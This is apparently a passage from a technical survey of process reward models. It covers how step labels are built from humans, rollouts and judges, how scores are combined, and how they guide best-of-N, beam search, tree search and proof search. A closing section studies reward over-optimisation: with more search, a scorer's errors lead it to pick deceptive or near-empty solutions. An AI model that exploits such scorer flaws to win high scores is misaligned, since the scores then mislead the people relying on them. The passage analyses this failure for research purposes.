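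Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected human step labels on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, with all solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. Users of the dataset can decide how to count neutral steps. Zheng and colleagues counted them as positive when they trained a PRM on the dataset for their *ProcessBench* study, so a valid step could count as positive even if it didn't lead towards a solution.

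Labellers stopped at the first error. The score for a whole solution is the product of its step scores, which Lightman and colleagues interpret as the probability that every step is correct. When this PRM chose among many sampled solutions, its choice was right on 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

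The labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also makes errors in PRM800K more frequent and more convincing than in the generator's ordinary output, so a score of 0.9 from a model trained on the dataset need not mean that 90 percent of such steps are correct.

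Experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level mathematics check each solution, and added up to two more if the three disagreed. They discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Among those they kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9 percent of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors.

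Labellers also need a convention for what counts as an error, and the conventions differ:

- *LeanPRM* (2026) derives labels from the proof checker Lean and marks the first step that lacks a justification. *ProcessBench* tolerates a gap unless it affects the solution's validity. One Lean label rejected a true statement about divisibility because the formal version named a library lemma in a form the checker did not accept.
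- *VersaPRM* (2025) accepts a logical approach even if it leads in the wrong direction, but rejects a step that would take extensive effort to verify.
- *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) asks only whether a step is valid given its prefix. In the counting example, the correct sum that follows the false claim could pass.

Labels for whether a step is useful are even less consistent. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of systems that search for documents before they answer. On answer steps, its labels agreed with a stronger model's at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the text added new useful information, kappa was only 0.12.

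Planning puzzles allow exact labels. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) generated about a million steps from puzzles such as Sokoban and the Tower of Hanoi, and graded each action with a planner that always finds an optimal solution. An impossible action scores 0, one that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, one that will have to be undone 0.5, a valid but inefficient one 0.75 and an optimal one 1. These grades are not success probabilities, because they combine legality, solvability and efficiency in one number. An action that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25 even though no solver can succeed after it, and an inefficient action scores only 0.75 even though a perfect planner would still succeed.

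### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so most large datasets since 2023 have used rollouts instead, following *Math-Shepherd* (2023). In that paper, a language model called the completer, the 7-billion-parameter LLemma, continues each prefix eight times, and a program checks the final answers. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without humans marking any steps. *Math-Shepherd* trained its PRM on hard labels because a language model can predict these as one of two special tokens. It named the tokens "has potential" and "no potential", which describe the target better than "correct" and "incorrect" would.

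Hard and soft labels give the model different quantities to predict. The formula in the table, $1-(1-V)^8$, is the success rate of a solver that gets eight attempts. A prefix from which half the rollouts succeed gets a positive hard label 99.6 percent of the time, and a prefix from which only 2 percent succeed still gets one 15 percent of the time. Hard labels therefore separate hopeless prefixes from the rest but hide most differences among promising ones.

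Labelling every step of a long solution takes many rollouts. OmegaPRM (2024) uses binary search to find only the first error, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains. It runs rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If some succeed, it searches for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. At eight rollouts per test, a 16-step solution then needs four tests instead of 16, or 32 rollouts instead of 128. OmegaPRM runs these tests within a Monte Carlo tree search, which stores partial solutions as branches of a tree and records the results of rollouts from each.

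Binary search assumes that once a solution has gone wrong, every later prefix fails too, and that rollouts reliably detect this. Neither assumption always holds. If the true value of a prefix is 0.125, all eight rollouts fail 34 percent of the time, and the search then goes to the wrong half. Correct prefixes can have values that low on hard problems.

### How noisy is an eight-rollout label?

If a prefix has value $p$ and the completer writes $N$ independent rollouts, the standard error of the success rate is

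$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}}\approx0.18$$

for $p=0.5$ and $N=8$. About 29 percent of such labels come out at 0.25 or lower, or at 0.75 or higher. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Measuring how much a step changed the value is harder still, since the difference between two such labels has a standard error of 0.25, larger than the effect of most steps.

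A PRM can average out this noise by learning from many similar prefixes, because the success rate is right on average. It cannot average out a difference in ability between the completer and the solver in use, or the difference between eventual success and correctness. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step by comparing its rollout success rate with the previous step's. People who checked 450 of these labels corrected 46.

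Li and colleagues built a PRM that predicts both a success probability and how reliable that probability is. Their model, BetaPRM, treats the unknown value $q$ of a prefix as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. The network outputs the distribution's mean $m$, which serves as the ordinary score, and its concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the distribution is narrow. The number of successes $K$ in $N$ rollouts then has the probability

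$$\Pr(K\mid N)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+m\kappa,\;N-K+(1-m)\kappa)}{B(m\kappa,\;(1-m)\kappa)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. Training makes the observed counts as probable as possible. The standard deviation of the network's belief about the value is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$. With $m=0.5$ and $\kappa=2$, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the standard deviation is 0.29. With $\kappa=38$ it is 0.08. Two prefixes can thus share a score of 0.5, one because the completer reliably succeeds half the time and the other because the network cannot tell.

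BetaPRM adds a second output to standard training, which already handles the counts correctly if $q$ is a single number. Cross-entropy against the observed ratio $K/N$ equals the negative log-likelihood of $K$ successes in $N$ independent trials, divided by $N$ and up to a constant. Li and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the fault when they present BetaPRM as a repair for standard training, which they say treats the observed ratio as if it were the true probability.

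The PRM was trained on mathematics problems with images, using 16 rollouts per prefix. When it was used to pick one of 16 solutions, accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. The selection rule also marked down solutions with many uncertain steps, so part of the gain may come from that rule. The PRM's ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed. The concentration describes uncertainty about the completer that supplied the training data, and it can be high even when the forecast is wrong for a different solver.

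### The Qwen comparison

Zheng and colleagues designed *ProcessBench* to test whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. They measure the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies exactly that step and the share of error-free solutions in which it finds no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so it is low if either is low.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare PRMs with 7 billion parameters that differed in their training labels. They trained two on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from eight rollouts and the other with labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge. They also trained PRMs on the original Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K. The last column below gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

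| Source of labels | Training examples | *ProcessBench* F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH (%) | Flawless solutions passed, Omni-MATH (%) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 64.9 |

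Training on human labels gave by far the best error detection, even though the human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, was the smallest and covers only MATH problems. PRM800K also has different problems and solutions from the other datasets, so the human labels may not account for the whole lead. The comparison between rollout labels and the judge's labels is more direct. Rollout labels gave better error detection on easy GSM8K problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9, but worse detection on the competition problems.

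This is expected if the labels measure value. On easy problems the completer nearly always succeeds from a correct prefix, so failure is a good sign of an error. On hard problems it often fails even from correct prefixes. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts rejected some step in nearly half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions. Those rejections were all mistaken as error detection, but some of the low scores may have accurately predicted how often the completer would succeed.

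The difference between predicting whether a step is correct and predicting whether the solution will reach the right answer is clearest in solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. *ProcessBench* includes 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2 percent of them, and one trained on human labels did so in 28.2 percent. A model that accurately predicts final success would lower a step's score little, if at all, for an error the solver is likely to recover from.

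The best way to combine step scores into a solution score also depended on the labels. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better than using the last score with human or judge labels, while the last score worked best with rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that a forecast at the final step already accounts for the whole solution, so multiplying it by earlier forecasts counts the same risks repeatedly. For example, a solution with step values of 0.75, 0.9 and 1.0 has succeeded, but the product of those values is 0.675.

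To get better labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the position of the error. About 40 percent remained, and training on these worked as well as training on all the judge's labels. They also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to get a positive hard label. Requiring one worked best, and each stricter threshold did worse. A lenient threshold shifts the label from whether this solver will probably succeed towards whether success is still possible, which is closer to whether the step is correct.

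The released PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, use both the filter and the lenient threshold and scored 73.5 and 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. Their labels started as rollout counts, but the filter discarded most cases in which value and correctness conflict. General language models did well on the same test without step labels. When prompted to find the first error, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

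### Predicting progress

Process advantage verifiers, which Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Rewarding Progress*, predict how much a step improves the chances of a second solver, called the prover. If $\pi$ is the policy that writes the solution and $\mu$ is the prover, a step's score is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. The prover has to be a different policy. If $\mu=\pi$, the score becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-\alpha V^{\pi}(s_t)$. All candidate steps from the same prefix share $V^{\pi}(s_t)$, so the ranking would be the same as with $Q^{\pi}$ alone.

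If the prover in the counting example is the best-of-4 solver and $\alpha=1$, the correct first step scores 0.750 + 0.058 = 0.808, and the false claim scores 0.125 − 0.582 = −0.457. The score is no longer a probability, and it depends on two policies instead of one.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, trained PRMs on progress labels and on ordinary rollout labels for the same 80,000 solutions. Progress labels led to higher scores than rollout labels on PRMBench, a test of many kinds of step error (49.6 versus 38.8), and on MATH problems (47.2 versus 45.4 percent), but required generating 2.4 times as many tokens. Their own method avoids most rollouts and instead measures how much a step raises a model's log-probability of the correct answer relative to several wrong answers. It used 2 percent of the tokens and scored 58.8 on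 PRMBench. Its labels measure how strongly the text already points to the answer, without letting the model reason further, so they differ from both correctness and value.

PQM, short for process Q-value model, learns an ordering instead of a number. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the general form of such training for any two steps or partial solutions $u$ and $v$. If the network outputs $f$, the modelled probability that $u$ is better is

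$$\Pr(u\succ v)=\sigma\big(f(u)-f(v)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only differences matter here. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a model trained this way can rank steps well without giving the chance that any of them leads to success.

### Errors, repairs and the final answer

Conditional reward modelling, or CRM, uses the rules of probability to link step scores with the outcome. Let $h_j$ be the probability that step $j$ contains the first error, given that no earlier step did. The chance that a solution is still sound after $t$ steps is

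$$\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-h_j)$$

and the value of this product at the last step serves as the prediction of the final result. A label for the final answer can then train the scores of all the steps that led to it.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that PQM and CRM both treat everything after the first error as invalid, although current models often correct themselves. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step. A break probability $b_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability $c_t$ is the chance that it fixes an outstanding one. The probability $g_t$ that the solution has no unresolved error follows from both:

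$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,c_t$$

With $c_t=0$, this reduces to the CRM product. As an invented example, suppose a solution starts at $g_0=1$ and makes a sound step with $b_1=0.02$, then a false claim with $b_2=0.95$ and $c_2=0$, then a correction with $b_3=0.02$ and $c_3=0.9$. The values of $g_t$ after the three steps are 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90. Without repair ($c_3=0$), $g_3$ would be 0.05.

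This score describes the solution as it stands. A prefix with no errors scores near 1 even if the problem is too hard for the solver to finish. Training ties the last score to the final answer. Gan and colleagues used outcome data that another model had filtered to remove right answers reached through bad reasoning. Their human labels came from PRM800K, which stops at the first error and so has almost no data on repair. Their PRM therefore has to learn repair probabilities mainly from final answers, but a right final answer can come from either a flawless solution or a repaired one. Even so, it improved on the Qwen model by 5.6 percent on average in beam search.

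### Step scores from final answers alone

An implicit PRM gets step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions. Start with a reference model $\pi_0$ and a trained copy $\pi_\theta$, and define the reward of a complete solution $y$ to problem $x$ as

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that solutions with right answers get high rewards and the others get low ones. To find the reward of an unfinished solution, split $y$ into the part written so far, $y_{\le t}$, and a continuation $z$. Then average $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the continuations that the reference model might write:

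$$\sum_z \pi_0(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_0(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,\pi_0(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\le t}\mid x)}$$

The terms in $\pi_0(z)$ cancel, and the remaining probabilities $\pi_\theta(z)$ add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a value for the prefix:

$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\le t}\mid x)}$$

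The reward for one step is the change in this value:

$$q_t-q_{t-1}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A step gets a positive reward if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Computing the reward takes one pass through each model and no rollouts.

The exponential in $q_t$ gives extra weight to the best continuations, so $q_t$ differs from the ordinary expected reward. If $\pi_\theta$'s solutions had the same distribution as the reference model's successful solutions, Bayes' rule would make each step's reward $\beta\log\big(V(s_{t+1})/V(s_t)\big)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the proportional change in the reference model's chance of success. Training does not guarantee that $\pi_\theta$ comes close to this ideal.

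The derivation also holds for any two language models that can write the same texts, including an untrained pair, so it is not evidence that the step scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested two implicit PRMs on *ProcessBench*. EurusPRM-Stage1 scored 31.2 and EurusPRM-Stage2 scored 31.3, about the same as the original Math-Shepherd PRM (31.5) and far below the PRM trained on human labels (56.5).

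### Reasoning before scoring, and training without labels

A generative PRM writes an analysis of a step before giving a verdict. Its score is usually the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no" after the analysis. GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter generative PRM from 2025, scored 74.3 on *ProcessBench*, while Qwen's PRM of the same size, which judges steps in a single pass, scored 73.5. GenPRM did better on the hardest problems (73.8 against 66.3 on Omni-MATH) and worse on the easier GSM8K problems (73.7 against 82.4). Written analysis seems to help most when a step is hard to check, although the two models also had different training data.

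Having a model write an analysis before it gives a score changes how it reaches the score but doesn't determine what the score predicts. GenAC, the reasoning critic that Shan and colleagues trained with final rewards, predicts a particular solver's success, while a generative PRM trained to find errors predicts whether steps are correct.

Gadetsky and colleagues used plus and minus signs to train a PRM without step labels or final answers. For a proposed first error at step $j$, they add the log-probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$. They found that the model judges better when it sees several solutions together, each with its proposed signs. But the total could then become very high if every solution was assigned the same error position, wherever the real errors were, so they added a correction. They then used reinforcement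 learning to train a PRM to propose positions with high totals. The finished PRM scores one solution at a time.

On *ProcessBench*, the PRM improved on the original model's separate judgements by up to 15 percentage points. This gain shows that the original model contained usable information about errors that its separate judgements did not reveal. But the PRM is trained to predict what the original model judges plausible, so it has no outside evidence to correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

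### Can a score made with hindsight serve as a forecast?

Some steps look wrong until later steps explain or correct them. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give their PRM the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps before it evaluates a step. The PRM then writes a four-part analysis covering the step's consistency with what came before, its use in what comes after, its own validity and its relevance to the problem.

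The versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters scored 74.3 and 75.8 on *ProcessBench*. Removing the later steps cut an earlier 4-billion version's score from 72.3 to 56.3 and raised the share of cases in which it placed the first error at the wrong step from 15.7 to 37.6 percent. The 16-point drop probably exaggerates the value of the later steps. Qwen's 7-billion PRM scored 73.5 without them, so a model built to work from the prefix can do nearly as well.

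GPRM's training data also limits what it could learn about repaired errors. PRM800K stops at the first error, so another model had to write continuations for the reinforcement-learning stage. After a wrong step, the developers kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. The data for that stage therefore included no solutions that recovered from a mistake, although such recoveries are a main argument for looking ahead.

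A score that depends on later steps cannot by itself guide the choice of the next step, because the later steps do not exist yet. During search, GPRM therefore has the solver complete each candidate before scoring it. With eight candidates per step, this raised token use by 71.7 percent and average accuracy from 48.6 to 55.0 percent. Part of that gain may come from the completions themselves, since each is a rollout showing where the candidate led on one attempt.

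The relation between the two kinds of score is an average. If $h(s_t,F)$ is the hindsight score of a prefix with later steps $F$, the corresponding forecast is

$$\mathbb{E}_{F\sim\pi}\big[h(s_t,F)\mid s_t\big]$$

the mean score over all the ways the policy might continue. A single completion gives a noisy estimate of it, and the result depends on the policy that writes the completion. If $h$ is simply 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the forecast is the value $V^{\pi}(s_t)$, and averaging over sampled completions is the Monte Carlo estimate.

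A PRM can also be trained on labels that use hindsight while its input contains only the steps so far. Math-Shepherd's labels come from completed solutions, but its PRM receives only the prefix when it gives a score, so it has to forecast. Developers could train a prefix-only model on GPRM's verdicts in the same way. It would learn to predict whether a step will look sound once the solution is finished, which can differ from both whether the step is correct now and how likely the solution is to reach a right answer.

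## How do step values guide search, and how much do they help?

Search means sampling several continuations of a prefix, scoring them, and using the remaining computation on those that score best. The policy's weights do not change.

The earliest methods for guiding search with step values had no trained scorer. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, a language model proposes several next steps, and a prompted language model then rates each resulting partial solution. A standard search procedure uses these ratings either to keep a fixed number of the best partial solutions or to follow one branch at a time and abandon branches with low ratings (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*). Self-evaluation-guided beam search, also from 2023, relies on the model's ratings of its own steps. Such methods are easy to set up, but they depend on how well a model judges partial solutions.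 Many later systems use a trained value model or PRM instead.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The simplest use of step scores is best-of-N selection, which involves no search during writing. The policy writes N complete solutions, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so developers need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a policy can start with step A or step B, follow either with one of two second steps, and then finish with a third. The scores here are invented.

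| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A1, end | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.53** | **0.82** | 0.65 |
| A, A2, end | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.70** | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| B, B1, end | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 | **0.95** |
| B, B2, end | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The minimum selects the solution through A2, the product and the average select A1, and the last score selects B1. In the Qwen comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score suits forecasts of success, which would favour B1. They found that the product or the minimum suits judgements of correctness, which would favour A1 or A2 respectively. The product also favours short solutions, even when their steps score lower. Five steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.59, while twenty steps at 0.97 multiply to 0.54.

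The rule for combining step scores broadly depends on the type of score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* multiplies the outputs of PRMs trained as correct-or-incorrect classifiers and takes the minimum for models with real-valued scores, some of which are not probabilities. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a PRM on soft rollout labels and got the best results from the last score. Although this rule ignores all earlier step scores, their PRM still chose better solutions than a model trained only on final answers. They suggest that training on steps mainly helped the network learn a better representation of solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final step, in which case the minimum and the last score are the same.

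Any such method has to beat majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. With eight solutions per problem, majority voting averaged 66.2 percent on the seven benchmarks of the Qwen comparison. None of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues first trained did better, although at least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7 percent of problems. A weighted vote combines the two methods by adding the scores of solutions that share an answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. If the solutions through A1 and A2 gave the same answer, their last scores would total 1.37, and that answer would beat B1's, which scored 0.95.

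Voting rarely works for programs, since two correct programs can differ in every line. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained *FunPRM*, a PRM that treats each function in a program as a step and averages the scores. When it chose among eight programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy on the LiveCodeBench benchmark rose from 77.1 to 80.9 percent. A scorer trained on whole programs reached 79.4 percent. The test had 131 problems, so the programs FunPRM chose solved about five more than o4-mini alone and two more than those chosen by the whole-program scorer. That two-problem difference is slim evidence that the step scores helped.

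### Searching step by step

Beam search uses the scores before the solutions are finished. It samples candidate steps, keeps the few prefixes with the best scores, samples continuations from each, and repeats until the solutions end. In the example, a search that keeps only one prefix picks A over B (0.90 against 0.60), then A1 over A2, and finishes with a score of 0.65. A search that keeps two prefixes keeps both A and B in the first round, then compares all four second steps and keeps A1 and B1. B1 ends with the higher score, so the wider search recovers from a first score that underrated B.

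Once beam search drops a prefix, it cannot return to it. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it stores every prefix it has tried and decides afresh each time where to look next. Each round has three phases. The search first moves down the tree from the problem, at each point taking the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $\bar V(a)$ is the average of the value estimates found so far at or below $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$, $N$ is the number of visits to all the actions available at that point, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for actions that have high probability under the policy but that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new prefix, it adds the prefix to the tree and gets a value estimate from a trained network, as in AlphaZero. It then includes that estimate in the averages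 of all the prefixes above.

Suppose $c=2$, every alternative has a policy probability of 0.5, untried actions start at an average of zero, and ties are broken in table order. The search then visits A, A1, B, the end of A1, B1, the end of B1, and A2. The low score of 0.65 at the end of A1 lowers A's average from 0.90 to 0.82, so the next two visits go to B. After seven visits, B's average is 0.80 and A's is 0.79, so the search has largely corrected the misleading first score.

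Developers vary each of these phases. When passing values up the tree, some systems use the highest value found below a prefix instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for programming, where tests reliably check correctness, and the average for mathematics, where scores are noisier.

### Value-Guided Search

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens with no clear division into steps, which makes step labels hard to define and produce. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2025) avoid this problem by training on prefixes cut at random points. For each of 45,000 mathematics problems, they sampled 14 solutions from four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They cut each solution at four random places and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it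 from each cut, which gave 2.5 million completed traces.

The value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts one of three outcomes at every token of a completion: correct, incorrect, or unfinished at the length limit. The value is the predicted probability of "correct". During search, the solver generates two blocks of up to 4,096 tokens from each prefix, and the system keeps the higher-valued half of the candidates. At larger budgets, it runs several such searches independently. The system then chooses the answer by a weighted vote over the finished solutions.

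Wang and colleagues tested this on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The 1.5-billion-parameter solver averaged 19.4 percent accuracy with a single attempt per problem. The table shows its accuracy with 256 solutions per problem.

| Scorer | Weighted vote | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 39.7 | |
| PRM from Math-Shepherd | 41.2 | 41.6 |
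| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2 | 45.7 |

Search with the value model beat majority voting by 6.0 points, of which 3.5 came from weighting the votes and 2.5 from the search itself. Results varied by about a point between runs or resamples, so the 2.5-point gain from search is the less certain of the two. Two controls support that gain. Choosing blocks at random, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy at every budget. The two older PRMs gained almost nothing from search, probably because their training data contained no long reasoning of this kind. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the same weakness more generally in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, where most scorers got much worse when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changed.

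Search's advantage over majority voting shrank with stronger solvers, from 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 solutions to 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter model with 64. On the 2025 AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 percent with search and 67.0 percent with majority voting. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's completions, and they recommend retraining the value model for stronger solvers.

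They also found that search needed less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy. Its solutions were 12 percent shorter on average, at 11,219 tokens instead of 12,793. They estimated that scoring takes far less than 1 percent of the computation used for generation, because the system uses a value only once per block. This estimate looks too low, because the value model must still read every token in a block to score it. Wei and colleagues approximate the computation needed to run a model as twice its parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer roughly doubles the computation for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and adds about a tenth for a 14-billion-parameter one. Reading a block is much faster than writing it, so the delay is smaller than these figures suggest, but generating 256 solutions with search still does not take the same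 amount of computation as generating 256 with majority voting.

### Searching for proofs

In formal theorem proving, a program can check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs for the checker Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Each action is a tactic, a short command that transforms what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates the value of the resulting state, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's uses both.

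AlphaProof's value estimates how much of the proof remains, as a negative number, rather than the probability of success. This is because training gives a reward of −1 for each tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, the value is that of the hardest subgoal. If two subgoals need three and seven more tactics, the value is −7 instead of −10, so the search measures the distance to a proof by the longest branch.

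A bad value estimate in AlphaProof wastes effort, but it cannot make a false proof pass, because Lean rejects any invalid tactic and the search succeeds only when every goal has a valid proof. More search therefore kept helping. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's TPU chips raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points, both on historical Olympiad problems and on a set from the Putnam undergraduate competition. Further training on variants of each hard problem added another 15 points. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after several days of computation.

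Newer provers keep this design. *Aristotle* (2025) uses one language model to propose tactics and estimate values, with a special token indicating which task to perform. *NanoProof* (2026) runs each proposed tactic in Lean immediately and discards the invalid ones. It makes a single search per theorem and, unlike a chess program choosing its moves, never commits to a tactic partway. *Reap* (2026) combines tree search with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, which proved 79.9 percent of the theorems in the miniF2F test set within 32 attempts each.

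### Why more search can lower accuracy

Without a checker, a system that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose eight prefixes all have a true value of 0.5, and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.18, about that of a label estimated from eight rollouts. The highest of the eight scores averages 0.76. With 64 such prefixes, it averages 0.92.

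Overestimation does no harm in this case, because every choice was equally good. It lowers accuracy when the largest overestimates go to bad prefixes. Suppose 40 percent of candidates have a true value of 0.80 and 58 percent have a true value of 0.20, and the scorer rates all of these correctly. The remaining 2 percent are hopeless, but something about them leads the scorer to rate them 0.95.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen one | Actual chance of success |
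|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

A little search helps a great deal, because four candidates nearly always include a good one and seldom include a deceptive one. With 64 candidates, at least one is deceptive 73 percent of the time, and the search then always selects a deceptive one. The selected candidate's score keeps rising with more search, while its chance of success falls.

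Snell and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments with Google's PaLM 2 on MATH problems. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often ended up behind. The decline came on easier problems. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard ones, and neither method achieved much on the hardest. They argue that the PRM is already mostly right on easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its mistakes. The PRM gave high scores to some beam search solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and to others that stopped after one or two steps.

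They also tried looking several steps ahead before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate. With the same amount of computation, this lookahead generally did worse than the other methods. Choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty worked better, nearly matching best-of-N with a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

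In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often a method got at least one correct answer among its finished solutions to a problem. With one finished solution each, PRM-guided beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead of ordinary sampling on GSM8K. With 32, it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 behind on MATH. They matched the methods by the number of finished solutions, but the search also sampled eight candidates for every prefix it kept. This extra computation partly explains the search's lead with one solution, and the search fell behind with 32 even though it still used more computation.

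To find the cause, they looked for the point where each failed search went wrong, using a value model trained on final answers. In 77 to 89 percent of failures, the search at some step discarded every candidate prefix that could still lead to the right answer. Choosing prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, kept a workable prefix up to 12 points more often. Their measure suits tasks with a checker, which can pick out the one correct solution among 32. Without a checker, a system can still return a wrong answer even when it has more correct solutions to choose from.

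Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the useful number of candidates. They assume one correct candidate among $n$, a gap $\Delta$ between its quality and that of the others, and random errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for all. The best wrong score then exceeds its true quality by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, which reaches $\Delta$ at

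$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

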